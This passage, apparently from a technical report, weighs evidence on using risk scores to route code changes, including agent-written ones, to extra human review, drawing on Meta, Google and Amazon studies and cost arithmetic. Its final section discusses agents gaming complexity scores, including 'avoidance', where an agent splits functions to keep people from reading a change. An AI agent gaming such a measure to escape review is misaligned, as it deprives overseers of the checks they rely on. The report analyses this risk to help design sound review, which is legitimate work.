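Meta's score predicts whether a change will cause a serious production failure, which is a much more direct measure of harm. The company calls these failures SEVs, short for site events, and reviews each one to establish its cause. These reviews avoid most of the guesswork in SZZ, the usual method of tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them.

The score began as a way to relax code freezes, periods such as the winter holidays when Meta stopped most diffs from merging. Under the earlier practice, described in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025), experts listed the most important parts of the codebase, and Meta blocked or questioned any diff that touched them. On past data, their list would have flagged 27.3% of diffs. The researchers compared it with two statistical models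 that flagged the same number of diffs.

| How to choose 27.3% of diffs | Share of incidents caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 27.3% |
| Experts' list of important code | 38% |
| Model that scores files | 56% |
| Model that scores diffs | 60.8% |

Moving from experts to a file model brought most of the improvement. The most important features of the file model were the number of earlier incidents, whether the file was part of the core code, and its line count. For the diff model, they were earlier incidents, the number of reviewers, and the number of files in the diff.

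In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta used the diff model to hold back 16% of diffs, and developers merged about a third of those anyway after giving a reason. The company merged 42% more diffs than in the previous winter and had 52% fewer incidents. These results are encouraging, but they compare only two winters, and other changes at the company may have contributed to the drop in incidents.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) lists the features of a later production version. Meta's engineers calculated nearly 100 candidate features and kept about a dozen, usually one from each group of closely correlated measures.

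| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Size of the edit | Lines added and deleted relative to file size; whether the diff creates new files; whether it only creates new files |
| Spread | Number of files in the diff; number of people who have modified those files |
| History and criticality | Earlier incident in the file; earlier incident in the folder; use in a highly critical service |
| Files touched | Total logical complexity; programming language |
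| Author | Whether the author created the file; number of diffs the author has merged |

The model is a logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of the features. Abreu and colleagues tested it on 181,052 diffs from July to October 2023, all later than the training data. Of these, 305 (about one in 600) had caused incidents. Flagging the 5% of diffs the model scored as riskiest caught 18.7% of the incidents, flagging 10% caught 27.9%, and flagging 50% caught 84.6%.

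This is among the best evidence for premise 3, because the test uses later data and incidents whose causes were carefully investigated. When the model flags 10% of diffs, it catches incidents at nearly three times the rate of random choice but still misses 220 of the 305. To catch most of them, a team has to flag half of all diffs. Incidents are so rare that nearly every flagged diff is a false alarm at all three flagging levels.

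The regression also has trouble distinguishing Change B from the harmless Change A. The same agent submits both to the same file, so the only feature that differs is the size of the edit relative to the file, which is larger for Change A. If the invoice file had caused incidents before, the regression might well flag both changes. None of its features captures the fact that only Change B removes a permission check.

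A smaller team that copies the method may have too few incidents to train the model. Meta used 855,282 diffs, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. At the same rate, a team with 5,000 changes a year would collect about 12 incidents a year, far too few to fit a dozen weights well. The training data also come from January 2022 to May 2023, before coding agents wrote much of Meta's code. Some features are hard to interpret for agents, because an agent may have merged thousands of diffs without remembering any of them.

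### Language models that read the change

A regression on indicators may flag a diff that can't cause an incident. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a diff that only adds comments, which the regression may flag because an earlier diff to the same file caused an incident. A language model can detect from the edit itself that it contains only comments.

The researchers tested several models on the 305 incidents. The best was iDiffLlama-13B, a public Meta code model trained further on the company's past diffs. Its input was each diff's title, the author's test plan and the edits, with no separate figures for complexity, earlier incidents or the author's experience. The researchers then fine-tuned it on diffs labelled 1 if they had caused an incident and 0 if they hadn't. The risk score is the probability that the model assigns to 1.

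| Model | Caught by flagging 5% | Caught by flagging 10% | Caught by flagging 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on indicators | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| iDiffLlama-13B without fine-tuning on incidents | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iDiffLlama-13B with fine-tuning on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

At the 10% level, the fine-tuned model caught 129 incidents and the regression caught 85. The advantage nearly disappeared at 50%, so having a model read the code helps most when reviewers have time for only a few diffs. The fine-tuned model also did better in another part of the company with 160 incidents, catching 39.4% at the 10% level, compared with 26.3% for the regression used there.

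The language model did worse than the regression when the researchers skipped fine-tuning and instead passed its internal representation of each diff to a small separate classifier. A larger model with 34 billion parameters, which had been trained on Meta's code but not on its diffs, caught only 35.7% at the 10% level even after fine-tuning. Apparently the model has to learn which kinds of edit have caused trouble at Meta, as well as how to read code.

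*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models, without fine-tuning, on commits from Amazon's Prime Video, with similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the edits, the description, some computed features, business context and six labelled examples. It flagged 78% of the risky commits, but only 16% of the commits it flagged were risky, compared with 5% of all commits. It did better than the older Sonnet 3.7. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better still.

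Abreu and colleagues still found the regression's features valuable, and describe adding the language model's score as another feature. According to Meta (2025), the production system, called the Diff Risk Score, is now a fine-tuned Llama model that evaluates both the code and facts about the change. It has 19 uses across the company. During a partner event in 2024, it let more than 10,000 diffs merge that a code freeze would previously have blocked.

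A language model's score is harder to explain to the people it affects than a regression's, because the model produces only a number, while a regression's score can be traced to factors such as a file's past incidents. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) shows an example of the message a Meta developer sees when the system flags a diff. The message lists earlier incidents in the same file and folder, then adds that the language model "predicts high risk based on diff content". It also recommends splitting the diff, writing a better test plan and getting a second reviewer.

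Liu and colleagues made the warning more useful by using the model's attention weights (numbers that determine how much each piece of input contributes) to highlight the blocks of code that most influenced the score. In past diffs that had caused outages, the top two blocks included the lines responsible 54% of the time and made up 26% of the changed lines on average. A reviewer who read only those blocks would save a lot of time but miss the cause in nearly half the cases. The researchers don't claim that the highlighting shows the model's actual reasons.

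### What happened when the riskiest diffs got another reviewer

Most of these figures come from replaying old data. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran a live experiment at Meta on 15,794 diffs in the riskiest 5%, reported in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. For a random half, the system assigned an extra reviewer and showed a warning if the diff's author tried to merge without resolving the risk. The author could bypass the warning by giving a reason. The other half went through the usual review.

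Authors abandoned 13% more diffs in the group with the extra reviewer. The number of comments rose by 6%, and 9.6% more diffs had a final version below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to merging rose by only 0.45%.

The evidence that reviewers read the diffs much more closely is weaker. The time reviewers actively spent looking at a diff rose by about 1%, which is surprisingly little if a second expert was reading it carefully. Engineers had complained that the system often chose people who lacked the relevant context. In a later experiment on the riskiest 2.5% of diffs, a new way of choosing reviewers increased reading time by another 11%, so the choice of reviewer may matter as much as whether the system flags the diff.

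The experiment measured review behaviour, not incidents. A lower final score shows that the diff's author changed something that affects it, but that change may not have made the diff safer. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect on incidents. If the 2023 rates still applied, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of diffs would cause an incident, or about 70 incidents in each half. The extra reviewer would have had to prevent about a third of those for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

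### RADAR, which decides what people need not read

Meta's RADAR system mostly uses a score to find changes that need less review, whereas the proposal uses one to find changes that need more. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how RADAR works. Suppose an agent follows a runbook, which is a prepared set of instructions for one type of job, and submits a diff to delete a function that nothing calls any more.

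RADAR first checks whether the diff is eligible. Over the previous 60 days, diffs from the same runbook must have caused no incidents, and people must have reverted or rejected few of them. The runbook must also have produced enough diffs to judge it by. Two runbooks that make identical edits can therefore get different treatment if one has a history of reverts. Each runbook also has a daily limit, which can be as high as 2,000 diffs if its record is good. Some diffs can't qualify, including those that touch open-source code or code subject to financial reporting rules.

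The second stage is the Diff Risk Score. The diff normally has to be among the safest 20% of all diffs, or the safest 50% if its runbook is on an approved list. For human-written diffs, the default limit is the safest 5%. Each part of the company can choose its own limits, and one has relaxed the limit for bots so much that the score hardly filters anything, relying on the next stage instead.

In the third stage, a language model sorts each edit into categories such as dead code removal, added logging or new tests, and checks for warning signs such as logic errors, performance problems and security holes. The diff passes only if all its edits fall into safe categories, the model finds no warning signs and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. This stage is the most likely to stop Change B. Deleting a permission check can affect complexity scores in the same way as deleting dead code, so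 the outcome depends on whether the model correctly identifies what `may_view` does.

A diff that passes every stage merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it, and one that fails any stage goes to a human reviewer. If a human-written diff passes the checks, however, its author can merge it at once and have somebody review it afterwards. Passing a stricter set of checks can remove the need for that later review. Scripts that make a fixed, fully specified edit can skip both the risk score and the language model once engineers have approved the scripts themselves.

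By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them, and at its peak it handled 25,000 a day. Its diffs had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and one fiftieth of the incident rate.

RADAR only handles diffs that it has already selected as safe, so these ratios don't show that it reviews code better than people do. In Meta's earlier results, the fine-tuned language model placed 88.5% of incidents in the riskier half of diffs and 11.5% in the safer half, so the safer half would have about an eighth of the riskier half's incident rate even if both received the same review. RADAR also requires a clean record from each runbook and excludes edits that a language model rates as risky, so a ratio of one fiftieth could arise without any benefit from automated review.

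Adams and colleagues say that the figures are not causal. They add in a footnote that experts examined all the incidents, and they seem to mean that the experts thought a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That judgement is relevant, but it was made with hindsight. A stronger test would send a random sample of RADAR-approved diffs to human reviewers and count the real problems they found.

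The evidence on where to set the threshold is also incomplete. Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues report that safety did not worsen, but they give no approval rate from before the change. Their revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 diffs together, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether reverts or incidents became more frequent after the change.

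The system shows that a company can merge many agent-written changes without a person reading them and still have very few incidents among those changes. It uses several filters, most of which are unrelated to complexity, duplication or smells. A company that adopted only the risk threshold would have a much weaker system.

### What complexity adds

The strongest case for including complexity in a working score comes from Prime Video. Kurup and colleagues collected 149 commits that had caused incidents and 2,831 that hadn't, and trained an XGBoost model, which also combines decision trees, on 28 features. They then removed groups of features to see which groups mattered.

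| Features used | F1 |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.846 |
| Only measurements of the code, such as complexity, nesting and length | 0.809 |
| Only type of change and style violations | 0.743 |
| Only size and spread of the edit | 0.565 |
| All except measurements of the code | 0.781 |
| All except size and spread of the edit | 0.848 |

Kurup and colleagues conclude that structural complexity drives the prediction and that the volume of edits is mostly noise. This would support the proposal, but their experiment doesn't separate complexity from file size. The best-performing group of features includes lines of code, comment lines, and the numbers of classes and functions, as well as cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. They didn't test a model that kept the length measures but left out complexity.

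The result may also depend on the model recognising particular files. A logistic regression, which can detect a simple tendency for complex code to be riskier, had an F1 of only 0.145. XGBoost must therefore have relied on more specific combinations of values, some of which could identify a file that had caused trouble. The 149 risky commits apparently come from 100 code reviews in 40 packages, and the researchers divided the commits at random, so commits from the same review could be in both the training and test data. A test on later months would be more convincing. The researchers plan to run the model silently alongside live events.

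The complexity measurements are approximate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 estimated most of the numerical features, which avoided the need for a separate tool for each programming language. On 60 samples, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with values from ordinary scripts. That is enough to preserve broad differences, but it loses the exactness that makes static measurements attractive.

Meta's regression includes the complexity of the files touched, but this is weak evidence that branching matters. The engineers kept one measure from each correlated group, and the final list has no separate feature for file length, which was one of the three most important features in the earlier file model. Complexity may therefore be in the later model mainly as a substitute for length. A Meta spreadsheet for choosing files to clean up also described its complexity column as a substitute for length.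 Abreu and colleagues did not report how many incidents the regression would catch without complexity.

The evidence for routing by history and criticality is stronger than the evidence for routing by complexity scores. Earlier incidents were the leading feature in both models that Mockus and colleagues tested, and RADAR applies the same idea to runbooks. The evidence is clearest for the content of the change, since the fine-tuned language model beat the regression at every level without receiving a complexity score. Its input included any branches in the edited code, but a two-line edit to a long file wouldn't show the file's total complexity.

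Meta also uses complexity scores to find old code for agents to simplify, and Adams and colleagues list this among the most common jobs for its runbooks. For that purpose, a score only has to identify code worth tidying. For routing changes to reviewers, complexity is probably about as useful as file length, and nobody has shown that it improves a model that already includes length, incident history and the importance of the service. Meta could test this by replacing complexity with a line count in the regression and counting how many of the 305 incidents the regression still catches.

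## What false alarms cost and where to set the threshold

A score can rank changes well and still not be worth acting on. Premise 4 requires the extra reviews to prevent enough harm to justify the effort. Whether they do depends on how rare the harm is, how often a second reader finds it, and how people react when most alarms are false.

### Reviews per incident

Abreu and colleagues tested Meta's Diff Risk Score on 181,052 diffs, of which 305 (0.17%) caused incidents. A reviewer who picked diffs at random would read, on average, 594 for each one that caused an incident. Using the regression on indicators to flag the riskiest 10% would mean 18,105 extra reviews. About 85 of those diffs, or one in 213, caused incidents.

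| Share flagged | Extra reviews | Incidents among them | Reviews per incident | Same, with the fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9,053 | 57 | 159 | 113 |
| 10% | 18,105 | 85 | 213 | 140 |
| 50% | 90,526 | 258 | 351 | 335 |
| 100% | 181,052 | 305 | 594 | 594 |

The score has improved since then. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. Even then, only one in every 99 flagged diffs would cause an incident at the 2023 incident rate.

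The share of flagged changes that are harmful rises quickly as harm becomes more common. At the 10% level, the regression flags 27.9% of the harmful diffs and just under 10% of the harmless ones. If those two rates stayed the same, one flagged change in 36 would be harmful when 1% of all changes are harmful, more than one in five when 9% are, and about two in five when 20% are.

Ordinary bugs can be that common. In the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, about one change in five caused a defect. *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (Herbold, 2019) used data on 15 open-source projects in which 9% of files were defective, ranging from 0.3% to 23% across projects. A team looking for ordinary bugs would therefore get far fewer false alarms, but each bug it caught would usually matter much less than an outage.

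### When an extra review pays

An extra review of a flagged change is worth its cost if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the change is harmful, *d* is the chance that the extra reviewer finds the problem, *L* is the loss avoided by finding it before the change merges, and *c* is the cost of the review. Dividing both sides by *p* × *d* × *c* gives the break-even point: *L*/*c* must exceed 1/(*p* × *d*).

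If one change in 213 is harmful and a review has a 50% chance of detecting the harm, reviewing is worthwhile only when the loss from a harmful change exceeds 426 times the cost of a review. For a half-hour review, that is 213 hours of an engineer's time, or the equivalent in lost revenue. A serious outage at a company like Meta probably costs far more than that, and a misaligned button costs far less.

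Both *L* and *d* are easy to overestimate. Herbold leaves the cost of fixing the bug out of the loss, because somebody has to fix it whenever it turns up. The extra reviewer helps only by finding problems that the tests and the ordinary reviewer missed, and these are likely to be harder to find than average. If the extra reviewer finds only 10% of them, the break-even loss rises from 426 reviews to 2,130.

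Even if reviews are worthwhile on average, some may not be. The next table splits the diffs into risk bands and gives the break-even loss for each, again assuming 50% detection.

| Diffs, ranked by the regression | Reviews | Incidents | Break-even loss, in reviews (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,053 | 57 | 320 |
| Next 5% | 9,053 | 28 | 650 |
| Next 40% | 72,421 | 173 | 840 |
| Safest 50% | 90,526 | 47 | 3,850 |

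If an incident costs as much as 500 reviews, the team would do better to flag only the riskiest 5% of diffs than the riskiest 10%. Flagging 10% breaks even overall if an incident costs as much as 426 reviews, but the second 5% breaks even only at about 650. The best threshold is the point where the last few diffs it adds are just barely worth reviewing.

Herbold shows that there is an upper limit too, because if the loss from an incident is large enough, a team should review everything closely instead of relying on a trigger. With 10% of diffs flagged, the other 162,947 include 220 that caused incidents, and closely reviewing all 162,947 would be worthwhile if an incident cost more than about 1,480 reviews. So a 10% trigger is better than giving an extra review to no diffs or to every diff only if an incident costs as much as 426 to 1,480 reviews.

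Sometimes a prediction model can't save money, whatever a defect costs. Tunkel and Herbold (2021), in *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential*, predicted which files in a release would have defects, and this was true of even their best model in 37% of cases. They also compared 20 standard performance measures, including precision, recall and AUC, with the potential savings and found no stable relationship. Their explanation is that the standard measures ignore reviewing cost, most of which comes from a few very large files. A trigger based on churn would have the same problem.

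Each review of agent-written code may also take more work. Rahman and colleagues' survey on who bears the burden of review cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Herbold's model also counts a bug that affects several files as caught only if the reviewer catches it in every one of them. With a 50% chance per file, the chance of catching a two-file bug is 25%. A reviewer who notices half of a bug can often trace the rest, so the rule is probably too pessimistic for a single change. It is more realistic when an agent spreads a task over several changes that each look fine on their own.

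### Google's bug prediction trial

The arithmetic so far depends on people acting on flags. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) reports that Google deployed a bug prediction algorithm across the company and found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour.

According to Peters (2013), who reviewed the paper, the researchers first showed volunteer developers the results of existing algorithms and asked what would make them useful. The developers wanted a message they could act on, an obvious reason for each flag, and a focus on files that were causing trouble now, not years ago. The researchers then adapted the simplest algorithm, which ranks files by how many bugs people have fixed in them, to give recent fixes more weight. The adapted version gave obvious reasons and focused on current trouble, but it didn't give developers a message they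 could act on, and the researchers blamed the failure on that.

Google later switched the system off. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes an explanation from the person who wrote Google's original announcement. Developers sometimes already knew a file was a trouble spot, and when they didn't, the flag gave them no way to improve it. It was like a compiler that called new code "probably buggy" without giving a location, and kept doing so after the developer fixed the bug. The team also worried that these flags would make developers overlook more useful warnings.

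This complicates the proposal, because a file's history is among the best predictors of bugs but makes a poor warning. A developer can't do anything about the fact that a file broke last month, whereas they can split a function with a complexity of 14.

However, Google attached its flags to files and left developers to decide what to do. A trigger that assigns a reviewer to a particular change gives that person a definite task. When Meta assigned reviewers to its riskiest diffs, authors abandoned 13% more of them, so people did react. The Google trial is therefore stronger evidence against showing people a risk label than against using the score to assign reviewers.

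### How many false alarms people tolerate

Google has had more success with static analysis tools, which search code for specific faults. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer who sees it takes no positive action. This definition includes correct warnings that nobody understands and excludes mistaken ones that lead someone to make the code clearer.

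Google allows no effective false positives for checks that stop the code from compiling, and up to 10% for warnings that appear during code review. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. If the "Not useful" rate for a check exceeds 10%, the team disables the check until its author improves it. Sadowski and colleagues say they chose 10% somewhat arbitrarily, but that it seems to suit developers and matches the limit at other companies.

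Google became strict about false alarms because of its earlier experience with a bug finder called FindBugs. In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of them but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to act on. Google later tried showing FindBugs warnings during code review, but stopped partly because effective false positives had made developers lose trust in the tool.

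If every harmless flagged change counts as a false alarm, a trigger for serious incidents can't come close to limiting false alarms to 10% of its flags. Meta's regression flagged about 18,000 harmless changes to catch 85 incidents, when a 10% limit would have allowed only nine.

By Google's definition, though, a flag on a harmless change isn't wasted if the reviewer asks for a missing test or gets the author to split the change. A team can measure this by recording what reviewers do after each flag. If they nearly always approve flagged changes as they are, the flags aren't useful to them, even if the score has a high AUC.

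The wording of the flag also matters. Developers kept complaining that one of Google's checks was wrong because they had misunderstood how a function worked. The complaints stopped when the team added the relevant rule to the check's message.

### How often reviewers find the fault

The 50% detection rate in the break-even calculation is a guess, but experiments suggest it's in a reasonable range. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a change with two planted bugs. 52 found one bug, 50 found the other and 30 found neither.

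*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with agent-written code. In the study, 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a bug that the supplied checks did not detect. For example, one program that tracked a customer's bill ignored refunds. Participants fixed the hidden bug in 28 of 71 cases (39%). At that rate, the break-even loss for Meta's 10% trigger would be about 540 reviews instead of 426.

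Results varied widely around the average. Participants fixed the hidden bug 75% of the time in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest one. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the bugs and beginners 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants were checking code they had just requested in small exercises, so professionals reviewing a colleague's change in a large project may do better or worse.

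Participants did more than run the supplied checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of the extra checking could not have exposed the bug. For instance, rerunning the example from the instructions did not test refunds. Participants ran a targeted check that revealed the bug in only 35 cases, and in five of those they failed to recognise it.

Participants also couldn't tell when they had missed a bug. In 79% of the cases where the bug remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A team therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when a change needs a second look, which is an argument for an external trigger.

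False alarms may quickly make reviewers less alert, however. When a task with a hidden bug came right after one where the checks had visibly failed, participants fixed the bug in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If a single success relaxes people, a reviewer who sees about 212 harmless changes for every harmful one won't stay alert for long.

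Telling reviewers what to look for can help much more than telling them to be careful. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 150 participants, mostly experienced developers. Asking them to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the change. A flag such as "this change removes an access check" is therefore likely to be far more useful than "high risk" or "complexity 14".

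The order of the files also affects whether reviewers find a bug. In *First Come First Served*, 61% of participants found one of the bugs when it was in the first file they saw, but only 36% did when it was in the last. For the other bug, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. A tool could use its risk score to put the most suspicious file first, without adding any reviews.

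One finding counts against using complexity to decide which code gets extra review. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to catch the defect if the file had high cyclomatic complexity, and less likely if the change covered many directories. Perhaps people already slow down when code looks complicated. If so, the number of directories changed may be a better trigger, because a complexity trigger adds reviewers where the first reviewer already does relatively well.

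### AI review before human review

Many teams now run an AI reviewer on every change, which affects what is left for a person to find. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs when only its five most serious comments on each change were counted. The best result five months earlier was 47.7%. The Opus 5 reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The 64.2% figure is more relevant here, because most of those bugs had got past whatever review the change received.

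When an AI reviewer catches more harmful changes, fewer remain among those a trigger sends to people, so the break-even loss rises. But AI reviewers did much worse on a company's private code, where finding bugs more often required knowledge of the wider project. They also missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of work, which gives a team a reason to send such changes to a person even if they don't contain more bugs per line.

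Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-generated reviews drew experienced developers' attention to the places the AI had commented on. The developers reported more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. A team that wants a careful, independent human review might therefore hide the AI's comments until the reviewer has read the code once.

### What volume does to reviewers

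Each extra flag can also make other reviews worse. One practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) says an engineer with 200 AI-generated changes to review in a sprint (typically two weeks) is "skimming, not reading". Reviewers surveyed by Newman and colleagues also reported fatigue from the heavier load.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes on GitHub. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also tended to have the largest drops in comments. The size of the changes stayed about the same, and approval of human-written changes in the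 same projects fell over the same months.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload. But they did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. If the code improved, reviewers would have had good reason to approve more of it and comment less. People may also have learned which mistakes an agent tends to make and read the rest less closely.

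Even a moderate loss of attention can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose Meta's reviewers find half of the problems when they read the riskiest 5% of diffs, which would stop about 28 incidents. If they read the riskiest 10% instead, they would see another 28 harmful diffs. But if the extra work lowers their detection rate from a half to a third, they would still stop about 28 incidents while doing twice as many reviews.

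### The changes that carry no flag

When 10% of diffs are flagged, one in 741 unflagged diffs causes an incident, compared with one in 594 of all diffs. An unflagged diff's estimated risk is therefore only about a fifth lower than average, which is little reason to read it less carefully.

Reviewers may still relax when a diff isn't flagged. Ordinary review failed to stop the 220 incidents from unflagged diffs. Suppose it stopped another 220, so that reviewers caught half of 440 harmful diffs. If they relaxed enough to catch only 40%, another 44 incidents would get through, slightly more than the 42 or 43 that the extra reviews prevent at 50% detection. Nobody has measured how much reviewers relax in this situation, but the effect would not have to be large to make the trigger counterproductive.

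A team can reduce the risk by assigning extra reviewers without displaying a score, or at least by labelling a change "low risk" only when the evidence supports it.

### Fixed limits, percentiles and budgets

A team can set its threshold in three main ways. A fixed limit flags every change above a certain value, such as a complexity of 10. A percentile flags the highest-scoring share of each repository's recent changes. A review budget flags as many of the highest-scoring changes as people have time to read closely. Suppose a repository receives 1,000 changes a week, and each rule currently flags 100 of them. The table shows how different events would affect the number each rule flags.

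| What happens | Fixed limit | Top 10% | Budget of 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents submit 2,000 similar changes | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| A new model writes more complex code, and 25% of changes exceed the limit | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| A quiet week, with 1,000 changes but only 1% above the limit | 10 | 100 | 100 |

A fixed limit is easy to explain, and authors can check their code against it before submitting. But the review workload can jump when a team switches models, even if the new model's code is no buggier. A percentile threshold adapts to this and to differences in style between repositories. However, it flags the same share of changes to a payment system as to example programs, and the same share whether the week's code is good or terrible.

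A budget keeps reviewers from being overloaded, but it catches a smaller share of incidents when volume rises. If Meta's volume and incidents both doubled while its reviewers could still read only 18,105 flagged diffs, they would be reading the riskiest 5% instead of 10%. They would catch about 114 of the 610 incidents and miss about 496, up from 220. The team would at least know that it needed more reviewers or fewer changes, while under the other two rules reviewers might quietly start to skim.

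Most teams should probably start by setting a budget for review time, because every flag becomes less useful when reviewers are overloaded. They should rank changes by the loss that an hour of reading is likely to prevent, not just by the chance of a bug. Otherwise, a few huge changes can use up the budget, as happened when Kamei and colleagues ranked changes by overall risk. Weighting by likely loss also puts a risky change to a payment system ahead of an equally risky change to an example program.

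The threshold can also vary over time. Abreu and colleagues describe three levels at Meta, which holds back the riskiest 5% of diffs at weekends, 10% in periods of medium impact, and 50% at times such as Black Friday, when an outage would affect far more users. This follows the break-even rule, because a larger possible loss justifies more false alarms.

### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged changes

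A team that looks closely only at flagged changes will find most of its problems there, even if the score is useless. To learn what the trigger misses, the team has to review a random sample of unflagged changes just as closely.

Suppose a team makes 10,000 changes in a year and flags 1,000. Close review finds bugs in 150 of the flagged changes. The team also reviews a random 500 of the 9,000 unflagged changes and finds bugs in 25, or 5%. That suggests about 450 of the unflagged changes have bugs, so the trigger catches about 150 of 600 buggy changes, a recall of 25%. Because the sample is limited, the true recall could plausibly be between 19% and 33%.

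The sample also shows whether the score helps. Here, 15% of flagged changes have bugs, compared with 5% of unflagged ones, so reviewing a flagged change is a better use of time unless it takes more than three times as long to read. If the two rates were equal, the team could drop the score and choose changes at random.

The recall estimate is still valid if reviewers miss half of the bugs, as long as they miss the same share in the flagged changes and the sampled ones. The shares will probably differ if reviewers know which changes were flagged, so the team should put both kinds in one queue without labels. The team can estimate what share of bugs reviewers miss by planting a few known bugs in test changes that can't be merged.

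Random sampling works poorly for very rare harm. At Meta's rate of one incident in 741 unflagged diffs, a sample of 500 would have about an even chance of containing no harmful diffs. To expect ten, the company would have to sample about 7,400, and reviewers would probably overlook several of them. Waiting for incidents to happen and tracing each one to its cause, as Meta does, takes much less work. Sampling is more useful for problems that can go unnoticed for months, such as a missing permission check that nobody has exploited yet.

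A team can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling changes just below the threshold more heavily than those further below it, and adjusting for the uneven sampling when it estimates recall. A slightly lower threshold would flag those changes, so the team can use the number of bugs found in them to judge whether lowering it is worth the extra reviews.

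## Whether agents could learn to lower the scores without improving the code

Premise 5 is that the scores keep their meaning once agents try to lower them. The main reason to doubt this is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure is useful because it usually tracks something that people care about but can't easily measure. When somebody rewards the measure itself, an agent may improve it without improving the thing it is meant to track. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay* (2026), which quotes the law in this form, gives the example of splitting functions excessively.

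### Three ways to a better score

Change A's spreadsheet function has a complexity of 12, so a trigger with a limit of 10 sends it to a reviewer. Suppose the agent sees the score before submitting the change and lowers the score below the limit.

The agent might make a *genuine improvement*, in which case the score falls because the code has improved. If the ten `if` statements all do much the same thing, the agent can replace them with a table that lists each special case and how to handle it. The function then has a loop and perhaps one test, for a complexity of 2 or 3, and a programmer can add another case by adding a row.

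The agent might instead make a *score-only improvement*. If it moves five of the tests into one new function and five into another, each new function has a complexity of 6, and the original is left with 2. All three are below the limit, but the code makes the same decisions as before, and total complexity has risen from 12 to 14. The benefit to a reader depends on whether the two new functions do distinct jobs.

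The agent might also make the same split to keep people from reading the change, which is *avoidance*. The code would be identical, so nobody could recognise avoidance from the code alone. The difference would show up when the team adopted another measure, because an agent that aims to avoid review would have a reason to lower that one too, while an agent that follows the complexity score would not.

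The trigger becomes less useful even when agents do improve the code. If they simplify every function before submitting it, few changes exceed the limit, and the scores no longer help reviewers find the buggy ones.

### Code Health feedback on 24,620 programs

Hagatulah and colleagues tested what an agent does when it can see its code's Code Health score. They had it clean up 24,620 programs, each once with the score and once without. The programs were solutions to programming-contest problems and averaged 109 to 167 lines, depending on the language. The agent had to find maintainability problems by itself in the runs without the score. In the other runs, it could call a CodeScene tool that listed the file's smells and gave its score, and the researchers told it to keep editing as long as the tool found problems. They then ran each program's tests, which the agent never saw.

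| | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better score, without feedback | 30.6% | 46.9% | 43.0% |
| Better score, with feedback | 69.6% | 81.8% | 77.2% |
| Passed the tests, without feedback | 62.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Passed the tests, with feedback | 59.8% | 68.6% | 78.7% |
| Better score and passed, without feedback | 17.6% | 33.6% | 34.4% |
| Better score and passed, with feedback | 42.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |

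Feedback raised the share of files with better scores by 34 to 39 percentage points but lowered the share that passed their tests by 2 to 9 points. The share that both scored better and passed their tests rose by 21 to 26 points, so the feedback worked as a way to get tidier code.

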